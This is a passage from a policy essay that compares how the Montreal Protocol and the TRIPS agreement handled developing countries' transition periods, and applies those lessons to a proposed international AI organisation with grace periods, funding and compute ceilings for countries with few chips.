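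These explanations are plausible, but the two cases can't confirm them. The treaties differed on funding, targets, monitoring and extensions, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most, or whether any one would have been enough. They also dealt with different problems. Damage to the ozone layer harms every country, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs faster than governments had expected. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed global limits in 1986. As rich countries stopped using CFCs, a developing country that kept its old factories would have found fewer buyers for its refrigerators. A country that delayed TRIPS could keep copying foreign technology, and its delay did little harm to others.

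Other developing countries under TRIPS had no fund like the Protocol's, but their transition had fixed dates, and Article 65 had no clause for extending them. India, which had a large industry making copies of patented drugs, began granting patents on medicines in 2005, when its extra time ran out. That suggests a firm date can work without much aid when a country has the capacity to comply and a lot of trade to lose. India was much better able to run a patent system than most of the least developed countries, so its record does not prove that they could have met a firm date too.

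### The Protocol as a model for AI

Christoph names the Montreal Protocol, along with the IAEA and the European physics laboratory CERN, as a model for his proposed AI organisation. He draws on such examples for general lessons about global collaboration, preventing misuse and sharing benefits. His phased entry resembles the Protocol's grace period but sets no deadlines for individual members. The Protocol's grace period included a freeze and dated cuts, without which it would have looked more like the TRIPS one.

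In AI, the Protocol's terms would best suit countries with few chips and small budgets. These countries could get extra time to register their chips, and money from a fund for staff and monitoring equipment, as long as they stayed below a ceiling. The original Article 5 also required countries to stay below a ceiling during the delay. The AI ceiling should apply to a country's total computing capacity rather than its capacity per person, since a large population doesn't make a training run safer. A country that exceeded the ceiling should lose the extra time at once, because it could finish a forbidden run before a committee had agreed on a plan with it.
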